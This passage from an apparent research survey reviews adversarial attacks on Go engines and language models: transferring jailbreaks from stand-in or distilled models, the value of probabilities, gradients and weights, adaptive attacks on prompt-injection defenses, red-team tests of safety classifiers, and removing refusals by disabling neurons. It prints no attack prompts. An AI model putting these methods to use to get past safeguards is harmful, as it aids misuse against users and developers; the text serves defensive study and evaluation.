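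To measure the value of past versions properly, researchers would have to give two attackers the same starting network and the same amount of computing, and let only one train against the intermediate versions. Existing results suggest that past versions may help most against a target that searches deeply, but they don't show how large the benefit is.

### How long an exploit stays useful

An update doesn't necessarily repair a blind spot. The original attack won all 50 games against the December 2022 network, which was larger and six months newer than the one the attack had trained against. Ordinary self-play had not fixed the problem. The attack's win rate fell sharply only after KataGo trained on examples of the attack.

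Attacks can work even on versions they were never trained against. The final attacker from the nine-round experiment trained only against the separately defended engine, yet it won 36% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits. In the reverse test, the continuous attack won only 5% against the separately defended engine. How much an attack weakens when the target changes therefore depends on the attack as well as on the size of the change.

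If an update does stop an attack, an attacker with query access can try to adapt it. Suppose that a developer retrains the target every T days, and that adapting the attack takes R GPU-days on G GPUs. If R/G is less than T, the attack works for this share of the time:

1 − R / (G × T)

If adapting takes 293 GPU-days (R = 293), as for the big attack, and the developer retrains every 90 days, an attacker with ten GPUs needs about 29 days to adapt and has a working attack about two thirds of the time. An attacker with three GPUs needs 98 days, so the developer always retrains before the attack is ready. This assumes that adapting takes the same compute each time and always succeeds, and that the developer obtains examples of every new attack, which may not happen if the attacker keeps the games private.

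Someone who has only old exploit records can't adapt in this way, but may still find engines that nobody has repaired. Wu's changes to KataGo don't help people who still use older KataGo networks or Leela Zero, whose final network dates from February 2021.

Developers can also lose a fix when they build a new system. Wu had corrected KataGo's play in the Flying Dagger, a complicated opening, by adding examples. Tseng and colleagues didn't have those positions when they trained their vision transformer. Ryan Li, a professional, played the opening against it, took an early lead and won. He agreed to avoid the opening in a second game and lost. Two games are weak evidence, but the first went as one would expect if the old weakness had returned.

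KataGo has since adopted transformers. KataGo's release notes (2026) describe the new models as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, and the first of them joined the public training run on August 25, 2026. Tseng and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that the new design alone will stop cyclic attacks. The new networks may still benefit from the positions that Wu and online players collected if those positions remain in the training data.

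## Attacks built on a stand-in model

An attacker often cannot inspect a target model, and its developer may notice and block anyone who sends it thousands of suspicious queries. The attacker can avoid both problems by practising on a stand-in model and turning to the target only once an attack works. This helps only if the attack transfers to the target.

Suppose an attacker finds a working attack on the stand-in for 80% of harmful requests, and 25% of those attacks also work on the target. The attacker then succeeds against the target on 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% of requests. More computing power can raise the success rate on the stand-in, but the fraction of attacks that also work on the target depends mainly on how many weaknesses the two models share.

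The method became well known through image classifiers. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that the company MetaMind ran online. They sent it images, trained their own network on the labels it returned, and used that network to design more images to send. After 6,400 queries, they altered digits to fool their own network, and MetaMind's classifier misread 84% of the altered digits. A digit classifier has only ten possible answers, so it is much easier to copy than a Go engine or a chatbot.

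### KataGo as a stand-in for other Go engines

In Go, Wang and colleagues trained a cyclic attack program against KataGo alone. It won 97% of its games against KataGo, but only 6% against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo both searched deeply enough to win most of their games against KataGo at 128 visits.

The attack program's few wins matter because it loses to amateurs and would have won almost no games against either engine through ordinary play. The 95% confidence intervals for its win rate are about 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and 1% to 8% against ELF OpenGo. Such low rates are enough for an attacker who can keep playing, since a 6% chance per game gives about a 71% chance of at least one win in 20 games.

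The more likely cause of the drop from 97% is that the program relies on KataGo's network for its predictions, and small errors add up over a long trap. If a trap needs 20 correct predictions in a row, a program that is right 99% of the time completes it in 82% of attempts, and one that is right 90% of the time completes it in only 12%. The drop does not show that the other engines lack the blind spot, because people have beaten both of them with the same attack. Deeper search is also a poor explanation, since the program won 72% of its games against KataGo at ten million visits. Wang and colleagues could have tested whether prediction errors caused the drop by letting the program consult Leela Zero's network during its search, without any further training.

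Attacks can transfer badly even between versions of one engine. For much of its training, the program behind the passing attack won more than 90% of its games against both the newest KataGo network and an older one, when neither used search. By the end it still won nearly every game against the newest network, but its win rate against the older one had fallen to about 22% because it had specialised in the network it was training against. An attacker with only a stand-in would not notice such a drop, because the results on the stand-in would keep improving.

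### Why jailbreaks transfer between language models

Text jailbreaks have transferred much better than the Go program did. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) describes an early case in which prompts built on two small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, succeeded more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1, and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5. Later attempts gave much less consistent results, and researchers disagreed about why transfer happens.

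Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, proposed that a jailbreak exploits how a model represents its input internally, and therefore works on other models that represent inputs similarly. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, making 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model, about two million in all.

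Another language model graded each answer from 0 (safe or useless) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). A prompt's "strength" on a model is the average of its ten grades, and its "success" is the highest of the ten. A prompt that gets nine refusals and one complete answer has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. The distinction matters because answers to the same prompt vary so much that, for nearly one prompt in five, the ten grades ranged from 0 to 1.

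To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless instructions, so that the models' refusal habits would not affect the result. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called a representation. The researchers took the representations from a layer about 80% of the way through each model and found the 100 other prompts whose representations were closest to each prompt's. If A and B are the sets of neighbor pairs in two models, their similarity is

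|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of pairs that the models share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two models that agree on 50 of every 100 neighbors have a similarity of 50/150, or 0.33. Two that arranged the prompts at random would agree on about one in 100.

The researchers then checked how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They measured how likely it was that a prompt that worked on the target had been stronger on the stand-in than a prompt that failed, where 50% is no better than guessing. Very similar models never had weak transfer by this measure. Some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer, so similarity seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

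This measure shows whether a stand-in ranks jailbreaks in the right order, which helps an attacker choose among them, but not what fraction will work. Similar models also tend to share training data and developers, and either could cause transfer without similar representations playing a part.

The published version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), adds that jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character transfer far more often than those written in a cipher. Angell and colleagues take this as a sign that attacks in natural language exploit what models have in common, while ciphers exploit the quirks of one model. Some of the difference also has a simpler explanation, since a cipher can't work on a model that can't decode it.

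### Training a stand-in on harmless answers

If similar representations cause transfer, an attacker should be able to improve a stand-in by making it more like the target. Angell and colleagues did this by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. In each of three pairs of models from different families, they trained the stand-in on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions from a public collection.

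The target never received a harmful request. This kind of training can weaken a model's safety training, so the researchers added 5,120 examples of the stand-in refusing harmful requests in its own words. A stand-in that no longer refused anything would be useless for practice, since every attack would work on it.

Training raised the similarity between Qwen 2.5 14B and its target, Gemma 2 27B, from 0.28 to 0.42, which means they went from agreeing on about 44 of every 100 neighbors to about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. These gains are large, since few pairs in the earlier comparison had a similarity above 0.5. Training a small Llama model on a larger one's answers changed their similarity very little.

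Jailbreaks that were strong on the stand-in then worked better on the target. This held for all three pairs and at every threshold the researchers used for calling a jailbreak strong, both for the existing collection of jailbreaks and for new ones they built using the stand-in's weights. The 2025 paper plots these gains but gives numerical effect sizes only for the changes in similarity.

A language model's harmless answers apparently carry some information about where its refusals will fail, so this result is more promising for an attacker with transcripts than the poker results were.

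The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations for the gain. Angell and colleagues compared each trained stand-in with the same model before training, so some of the gain might have come from training on any good model's answers. They could have tested this with a stand-in trained on a third model's answers. They also averaged over the jailbreaks that were strong on the stand-in, and training can change which jailbreaks qualify. If training made the stand-in harder to break, only the most powerful jailbreaks would still count as strong, and the average would rise even if the models had become no more alike.

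Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, study "subliminal learning", in which a student model picks up a teacher's unwanted traits from data that shows no sign of them. They altered two teachers to varying degrees and trained students on harmless data alone to measure how much of the change the students picked up. If a target's weaknesses transfer in the same way, a stand-in trained on its harmless answers could inherit some of them directly, in addition to resembling the target in general.

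### How many answers a stand-in needs

Angell and colleagues used 52,000 answers, but a smaller number might have been nearly as good. Similarity rose sharply near the start of training and leveled off well before the stand-in had seen all the examples. However, transfer did not follow the similarity curve exactly, and they did not report how it changes with the number of answers.

Even the full 52,000 answers would cost only about $156, at 300 tokens (word fragments) per answer and $10 per million tokens. The paper's experiments took less than two weeks in total on one server with eight GPUs. A developer who watches for harmful requests would see nothing unusual, because the attacker sends none until the attack is ready.

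The attacker may not need to query the target. The 52,000 instructions were general and not designed to probe it, so a published archive of equally varied conversations might work about as well. Angell and colleagues did not test this, and an attacker would probably need more than 52,000 real conversations to get the same variety.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That is about 300 times as many answers as Angell and colleagues used. Even the smallest of the three campaigns, with more than 150,000 exchanges, collected almost three times as many as they did. According to Anthropic, the companies wanted to improve their own models, not to find jailbreaks, but anyone with such a collection could also use it to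 train a stand-in.

It is less clear how well a stand-in for a leading model would work. The largest target in the distillation experiments had 27 billion parameters, and its student was about half that size. Angell and colleagues suspect that a student's capacity limits how closely its representations can match the target's. If so, distilling a much larger model into a small student might help little.

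### Models with a public parent

Sometimes a good stand-in already exists. Many companies build products by fine-tuning a public model, which means training it further on their own data. Even if the fine-tuned model is private, anyone can download the original public model and use it as a stand-in.

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how much access to the parent helps an attacker. They fine-tuned eight public chat models on five tasks each, such as mathematics and programming, to make 40 targets. The attacker knew which parent a target came from but could not query the target before the attack. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests for which an attack worked on both the model used to build it and the target. Each figure is an average over all the targets, with the range across the eight parents in brackets. GCG and AutoDAN are existing automated attacks.

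| Attack | Built with the target's own weights | Built with the parent's weights |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 50% (30–70%) | 22% (9–40%) |
| AutoDAN | 60% (7–100%) | 37% (3–79%) |
| Tan and colleagues' new attack | Not in this comparison | 76% (63–89%) |

Having the target's weights instead of the parent's added 28 percentage points for GCG and 23 for AutoDAN. The choice of method mattered more. Using only the parent, the new attack beat GCG with the target's weights on all eight groups of targets, and AutoDAN with the target's weights on four. A developer who tested a private model only with the older attacks would therefore underestimate what an outsider could do. These results don't show that a parent is more useful than the target, since someone with the target's weights could adapt the new attack to them.

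For each target, the new attack also had the help of the other four models fine-tuned from the same parent. A real attacker could make such models with some additional training.

Attacks built on an unrelated stand-in usually worked much less often. Tan and colleagues also ran GCG on a fixed pair of models, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. The prompts worked 40% of the time on models descended from Llama 2 7B, but only 9% of the time on average for the other seven parents. The rate was 0.6% for descendants of Llama 2 13B, a larger model from the same family, so a shared family is a poor guide to whether attacks will transfer.

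The new attack was less sensitive to the choice of parent. It generally worked best with the right one, but it still succeeded more than 60% of the time in many mismatched pairings. Extra training on human preferences, a common way to make models safer, did not stop the attack. For targets fine-tuned on one general task, this training lowered its success rate from 62–83% to 54–76%.

Tan and colleagues could also predict whether a jailbreak would carry over from one of the parents to a fine-tuned model they had not used to train the predictor, with about 75% accuracy or better. They used only the parent's representation of the prompt, which fits Angell and colleagues' explanation. How impressive this is depends on how many jailbreaks carried over. If a quarter did, always guessing "no" would be right 75% of the time.

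### Trying many candidates

A search on a stand-in usually produces many possible attacks, and the one that works best there may not work best on the target. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) compared sending only the most promising candidate with sending every candidate from the search, up to 240 for each harmful request. They used 50 requests and checked the successes by hand. The table gives results with R2D2, a small open model, as the stand-in, and with three stand-ins combined.

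| Target | Best candidate, one stand-in | All candidates, one stand-in | All candidates, three stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12% | 66% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 90% | 86% |
| o1-preview | 10% | 24% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 96% | 96% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Sending every candidate helped greatly on most targets, but an attack that otherwise needs almost no contact with the target may then need 240 queries per request. Part of the gain comes from having more tries, since Chouldechova and colleagues showed that a model may eventually answer a harmful request if someone keeps repeating it, even without a jailbreak. Sending the best candidate 240 times would have shown how much the variety of candidates added.

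With only 50 requests, small differences mean little. When Llama 2 was the stand-in, success on o1-preview fell from 10% to 6% (five requests to three) when the researchers used all the candidates instead of one. The full set includes the best candidate, so the drop was probably due to chance.

Combining stand-ins clearly helped attacks on the two well-known models that had resisted best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. An attack that works on three models is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them. All six targets date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models companies offer now.

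Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 with extra safety training and a strict filter, blocked nearly everything. The closest stand-in was another hardened version of Llama 3, but it had no such filter, so an attacker could not practise against one.

### When attacks do not transfer

The most striking failures of transfer involved images. Some language models accept pictures, and an attacker with the weights can adjust a picture's pixels until the model answers a harmful request. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tried this on more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). The pictures worked reliably on the models used to build them but almost never on others, even when the researchers built a picture on several models at once. They found partial transfer only between nearly identical models, such as the same model at two stages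 of training.

This was puzzling because altered pictures do transfer between image classifiers, and text jailbreaks transfer between language models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain the difference by where the attack acts. Attacks on the input that models share can transfer, but attacks on a model's internal representations transfer only if the other model arranges its representations in a similar way.

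As a simplified example, suppose model A represents an input as a list of numbers h and computes its answer as w · h, where w has length 1. Model B represents the same input as Rh, where R is a rotation, and computes (Rw) · (Rh). Rotating both vectors does not change their dot product, so the two models always give the same answer, and any change to the input affects both answers equally.

Suppose an attacker adds w directly to the representation. Model A's answer rises by w · w = 1. Model B's answer changes by (Rw) · w, which is the cosine of the angle between w and Rw. If R turns w by 90 degrees, the attack has no effect on B. With 1,000 numbers in the representation and a random rotation, the effect on B would typically be about 3% of the effect on A, and would be as likely to lower the answer as to raise it.

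*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later account of the same idea, points out that text enters through a shared vocabulary of discrete tokens, while each model uses its own component to convert images into internal numbers. An image jailbreak therefore behaves like a direct change to one model's representations, even though the image is an ordinary input. Such attacks can still transfer between models whose internal geometry matches, so the failures to transfer that Schaeffer and colleagues found do not mean that images are safe.

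Tan and colleagues proposed a defense for fine-tuned models in which the developer secretly reorders and rescales the parent's weights before fine-tuning, without changing any of its answers. Across descendants of four parents, this cut the success rate of their new attack from 67–89% to 18–31%. The attack is text, so a prompt that works on the public parent must work equally well on a rearranged copy that gives the same answers. The protection must therefore come from the fine-tuning, which presumably moves the rescaled model further from its parent. A developer relying on this defense would want to know whether it still works with other fine-tuning methods.

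Jailbreaks also transfer unevenly from large models to small ones, but defenders can still use this transfer. Cai and colleagues built 30,000 jailbreak prompts on three large models and tried them on six small ones with at most a billion parameters each. The small models' share of unsafe answers differed noticeably between malicious and harmless prompts. A developer can therefore have a small model draft several answers and a safety filter read them before the large model responds. This reduced the share of missed jailbreaks by 32% on average compared with a filter that read only the prompt, though the benefit varied greatly from case to case, with a standard deviation of 33%.

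## Text, probabilities and weights as aids to jailbreaking

An attacker who works directly on the target model doesn't need attacks that transfer from another model. Most attempts still fail, so progress depends on how much the attacker can learn from each failure. *Adversarial Reframing* (2026) notes that private models seldom expose full gradients or word probabilities, so most outsiders see only the replies.

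### What each kind of access adds

An attacker who sees only replies learns whether each attempt worked. If one attempt in a hundred works, a yes-or-no result carries about 0.08 bits of information on average, so the attacker learns slowly. The wording of a refusal can reveal more, such as which part of the request the model objected to.

Word probabilities show how close a failed attempt came. Sabbaghi and colleagues describe the usual method, in which an attack program picks an opening y that a compliant reply might begin with and calculates, for each prompt P,

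L(P) = −log Pr(y | P)

Suppose the probability that a model begins its reply with the words an attacker wants is one in a billion for one prompt and one in a million for another. The model will refuse both prompts practically every time, so an attacker who sees only the replies can't tell which prompt is better. An attacker who also sees the probabilities knows that the second is a thousand times more likely to produce that opening, and can keep refining it.

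Gradients help the attacker choose what to change. Suppose a program is editing 20 tokens of a prompt, and the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Testing every possible single-token change would take about 640,000 runs of the model, whereas one gradient calculation estimates the effect of every change. These estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one, so the program still has to test the most promising replacements.

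A fine-tuning service lets customers train a company's model on their own examples without seeing its weights. An attacker can use it to change the model's behavior instead of searching for an input that jailbreaks it. Someone with the weights can do the same training in private and also switch off parts of the network.

### The same models under different attacks

GCG, the gradient-based attack from 2023, usually takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 tokens, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). PAIR, a method from later in 2023, uses a second language model to write a prompt, read the target's reply and try again. Wu and colleagues report that it found jailbreaks in fewer than 20 queries. In 2024 researchers showed that a random search guided by word probabilities could work without gradients, although it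 could take as many as 10,000 steps.

Sabbaghi and colleagues ran these methods on the same five open models, along with their own probability-guided method and TAP, which extends PAIR by exploring several lines of attack at once. As in their transfer tests, they used 50 harmful requests and manually checked the successes that an automated grader reported.

| Target | GCG (gradients) | Random search (probabilities) | PAIR (replies) | TAP (replies) | Sabbaghi and colleagues' method (probabilities) |
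|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 48% | 34% | 48% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44% | 100% | 66% | 76% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B, hardened | 2% | 0% | 22% | 32% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B, hardened | 6% | 0% | 32% | 40% | 70% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 12% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The gradient attack, GCG, did worse than both replies-only attacks on every model. This means that GCG makes poor use of gradients. Having them doesn't put an attacker at a disadvantage, since an attacker could run PAIR on a downloaded model too. The last three models had also been trained against attacks that, like GCG and the random search, insert meaningless strings of tokens.

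The new method is better evidence of how much probabilities help, because it used the same attacker model as PAIR and TAP. It beat TAP by 12 percentage points on three of the models and by 30 on a fourth. The comparison wasn't even, however, because the new method could send 240 prompts per request and also made about 1,900 probability calculations. The test also had just 50 requests, so a difference of 12 points is only six requests.

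The skill of the attacker mattered at least as much. When the researchers switched to a weaker attacker model, PAIR's success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 66% to 20%, while that of their own probability-guided method fell from 88% to 64%, so the gap between them grew from 22 percentage points to 44. A capable attacker can perhaps infer from a refusal much of what a weaker one needs the probabilities to learn, but this is one comparison on one target model.

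Probabilities also seemed to help a search keep finding successful attacks in later rounds. Over 15 rounds against Llama 2 7B, 37% of the probability-guided method's successful attacks came after the third round, compared with 11% of PAIR's. After several refusals, PAIR tended to drift from the original request toward a more innocent one.

Probabilities can mislead an attacker because they measure the chance of a particular opening rather than of a harmful answer. Successful attacks on the hardened Llama 3 often didn't produce the expected opening, and in some the model first refused and then complied. Nasr and colleagues saw an automated attacker exploit its own scoring rule by repeating a string many times. The repetition made the target more likely to echo the string, which raised the score without revealing anything about the defense.

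An ordinary instruction to the target model can change an attack's results more than a change of access does. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models with PAIR, the probability-guided random search and AutoDAN, which they class as a white-box attack. They prepared each attack against the model's default setup, then added a system prompt (standing instructions before the conversation) that gave the model a personality. None of these prompts concerned safety.

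On Llama 2 7B, one personality prompt raised the random search's success rate from 2% to 58%. On Llama 3.1 8B, another lowered AutoDAN's success rate from 54% to 2%. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities made the attack more successful than it was against the default setup. Sabbaghi and colleagues reported 48% for the random search on Llama 2 7B, using different requests and a different grader, so when two papers test different levels of access, the difference in their success rates could easily come from something other than access.

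### Visible reasoning and knowledge of the defense

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an attacker who can read it may learn why the model refused a request. There is little evidence on how much this helps. Kaneko and Baldwin's attacks needed the fewest queries when the full reasoning was visible. Wu and colleagues describe an attack that gets past refusals by putting a model's own reasoning back into the prompt. Hiding the reasoning would make both kinds of attack harder.

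Knowing how a defense works can help as well. Nasr and colleagues tested this with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. The defense, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions both times, MELON flags an injection. On Llama 3.3 70B, an automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with access to MELON's paper and implementation.

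This is one of the few comparisons that changed only the attacker's information and kept the model and search method the same. The 19-point gain came from documentation, without any additional output from the model. The attack did well even without the documentation because it found injections that happened to get past the second run.

### Automated and human attacks on published defenses

MELON was one of 12 published defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program that used little computing. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, used much more computing, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

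They used gradients against only one of the 12 defenses, a protective prompt, and succeeded on 96% of requests. A language model they trained by trial and error to write attacks reached 98%. They call current gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly with text.

Gradient methods had been much more successful with images. An attacker can change every pixel slightly and follow the gradient in small steps, and programs that did this broke defenses far better than any person could, while needing little computing power. Text doesn't allow such small steps, because changing one word can alter a model's reply unpredictably. Gradient searches also usually produce strings that look like gibberish, which are easier for a filter to recognise. People can instead invent a situation in which a harmful request seems reasonable. Wu and colleagues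 found the same weakness in DeepSeek's models, which resisted some automated attacks fairly well but failed more often against prompts that people had written.

To compare human and automated attacks, Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote prompt injections and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but were not told which defenses they faced. In 29 scenarios, the researchers also ran an automated search in which a language model proposed and revised attacks. An automatic check determined whether the agent had carried out the attacker's task.

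| Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios won |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search | Up to 800 queries, one run | 69% |
| All participants together | Varied; usually fewer than 500 people | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | Varied | 75% |

The 100% figure overstates the humans' advantage, because a scenario counted as won if anyone succeeded, while the program had a single run. Nasr and colleagues expected that several independent runs would help the program considerably. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios, and the program beat two of them. The program used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate its attacks, so a newer model might also close the gap.

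When the search succeeded, it often needed few queries. With no added defense, the median before the first success was 13 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 against GPT-5 Mini. These medians exclude scenarios where the search never succeeded, which were a quarter of the GPT-5 Mini scenarios and none of the Gemini ones.

### How query budgets change the ranking

In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared 11 attacks that use only a model's replies. They allowed each attack up to 100 queries for each of 200 harmful requests and recorded the success rate after every query. They argue that queries are the right thing to count because every attack needs them and companies restrict them through rate limits, abuse detection and account suspensions.

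The best attack depended on how many queries were allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded on 61% of requests within five queries, compared with 44% for a method that sends random variations of the request. After 100 queries, the random method had succeeded on 96% and TAP on 92%. A set of eight ready-made templates, which needed no attacker model, succeeded on 91% of requests on average across five targets. The most efficient of the 11 attacks reached 99% with about four queries to the target per request, but it also sent many more queries to its own attacker model, and the target's developer would never see those.

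He and colleagues then built a new attack that succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 queries. A reply counted as a success only if GPT-4o gave it the top score. The earlier comparison used a filter that labels text as safe or unsafe, so some of its successes may have been unsafe answers of little use to anyone.

PAIR needed about the same number of queries in 2023. An attacker who sees only a model's replies therefore doesn't seem to need many more queries than before for ordinary harmful requests, although the comparison is loose because the models, requests and graders differed. Companies have put much more effort into guarding against misuse in a few dangerous subjects.

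### Tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic protects its models with classifiers, which are separate models that check conversations and block harmful ones about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In these tests, attackers had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions. Like the cyclic attack in Go, a universal jailbreak takes a lot of searching to find but can then be reused.

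Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a paid test and a public one. In the paid test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype, for a reward of up to $15,000. None found a strategy that worked on all ten questions. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

The public test, in February 2025, used a more practical version and eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 people who got past at least one question and estimated that together they spent 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

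Anthropic didn't change the classifiers during the public test. Participants could also submit answers to an automatic grader, whereas a real attacker would have to test dangerous instructions by following them. Both conditions made the search for jailbreaks easier than it would be in practice.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report on four later systems. They call an attack high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

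| System | Queries by testers | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Output checked together with input | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the paid program |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 (about 1,736 hours) | 1 | None |

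Expert testers outside the paid program did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The final version had the lowest rate of high-risk attacks per query, but the counts are small. If it had been as vulnerable as the first system in the table, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between tests.

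Hours are just as easy to misread. The person who found the one high-risk attack on the final version took 30 hours, but all the testers together spent 1,736. The 30-hour figure leaves out the time spent by everyone who failed. The total is a better guide to how long an attacker's search will probably take, unless the attacker has reason to think they are unusually good.

Some of these attacks also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two that disguise the request and the reply. On difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other. An attacker can therefore get past the classifiers and still receive bad advice.

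### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures how hard a system is to jailbreak by how long the institute's experts take to do it. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, using requests about biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the older system and more than seven hours for the newer one. They have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested.

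Prior knowledge explains part of the difference between 10 minutes and seven hours. The experts used a publicly known weakness in the 10-minute case but had to develop a new attack for the newer system, which also had a newer safeguard. The seven-hour attack was the work of specialists with years of experience, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

The time varies just as much within a single model. Davies (2025), a member of the institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking one system took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Across recent models from different companies, the experts needed between about 30 minutes and five hours. Davies attributes the longer times to targeted investment in safeguards, not to the models' growing intelligence. In data from a public attack competition, general ability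 explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

### Changing the model instead of the input

The attacks described so far all search for an input that the model handles badly. Someone with the weights doesn't need such an input, because they can remove the model's tendency to refuse and then ask directly. This produces a different model that keeps most of the target's knowledge, so it doesn't strictly count as finding a blind spot in the target.

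Refusals are easy to remove because they depend on a small part of the network. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) tested attacks that disable a small set of neurons and one that suppresses a single direction in the model's internal activity. A grader scored each answer from 0 (a refusal or useless reply) to 1 (a fully specific and convincing harmful answer). The table also shows how often the unaltered models answered harmful requests reworded in ten ways, with one try at each.

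| Model | Average score, neurons disabled (best of five stages) | Average score, one direction suppressed | Reworded requests answered, unaltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.75 | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 | 0.57 | 53% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.70 | 69% |

The table doesn't show how many points the weights add, because the last column uses different requests and a different grader, and a patient attacker would send more than one version of each request. The difference in effort is clearer. An attacker with only replies may have to search again for each request, or find a universal jailbreak and hope that nobody fixes the weakness. An attacker with the weights only has to alter them once, and the altered model then answers new requests without further work. According to Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, disabling the neurons usually does little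 harm to the model's general abilities, although disabling all of them at once can noticeably weaken it.

*Activation Surgery* (2026) reports that editing Llama 4 Scout's internal activity succeeded on 40% of requests about cyberattacks with one attempt and 69% with up to three. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success on every request, three attempts would have reached 78%, so some requests must have been harder than others. The paper omits comparisons with other jailbreaks because papers define success so differently.

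Query counts can also understate the computing that attacks of this kind need, since much of the work happens inside the model. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) counted both the queries and the internal work for an attack on Llama 2 7B under six defenses. The attack still used no more total computing per success than attacks that changed only the prompt.

Developers can make refusals harder to remove. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko retrained the four models while gradually disabling the neurons that refusals depended on, which forced the models to learn to refuse in other ways. They then restored the neurons. The first-column scores for disabling neurons fell to between 0.11 and 0.33, and the share of reworded requests that the models answered fell to between 13% and 33%.

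Wu and colleagues treat fine-tuning as outside the scope of their defense. They cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples greatly weakened a model's safeguards. Someone who can't find the right neurons can fine-tune the model instead.

A fine-tuning service carries a similar risk, but the company still holds the weights. It can therefore inspect the training examples, test the resulting model, keep its classifiers running and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The AI Security Institute still warns that such services may introduce weaknesses that are hard to fix.

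### Do weights matter less than expected?

These results give some support to the view that keeping weights private achieves little. Attackers who saw only GPT-5's replies succeeded on most requests within 20 queries. Expert testers have broken every system that the AI Security Institute examined, and gradients, which only the weights provide, have so far added little to the search for jailbreaks. If patient querying finds jailbreaks anyway, withholding the weights mainly delays attackers.

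A company can monitor queries and respond by limiting their number, investigating users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, closing accounts and repairing weaknesses. Under such monitoring, even a small increase in the number of queries an attacker needs can greatly reduce the chance of finishing undetected. Suppose a company has only a 5% chance of detecting each attempt and closes the account as soon as it detects one. An attacker who needs 13 attempts, the median against Gemini 2.5 Pro in the automated search, would finish undetected about half the time. One who needs 58, the median against GPT-5 Mini, would do so about 5% of the time.

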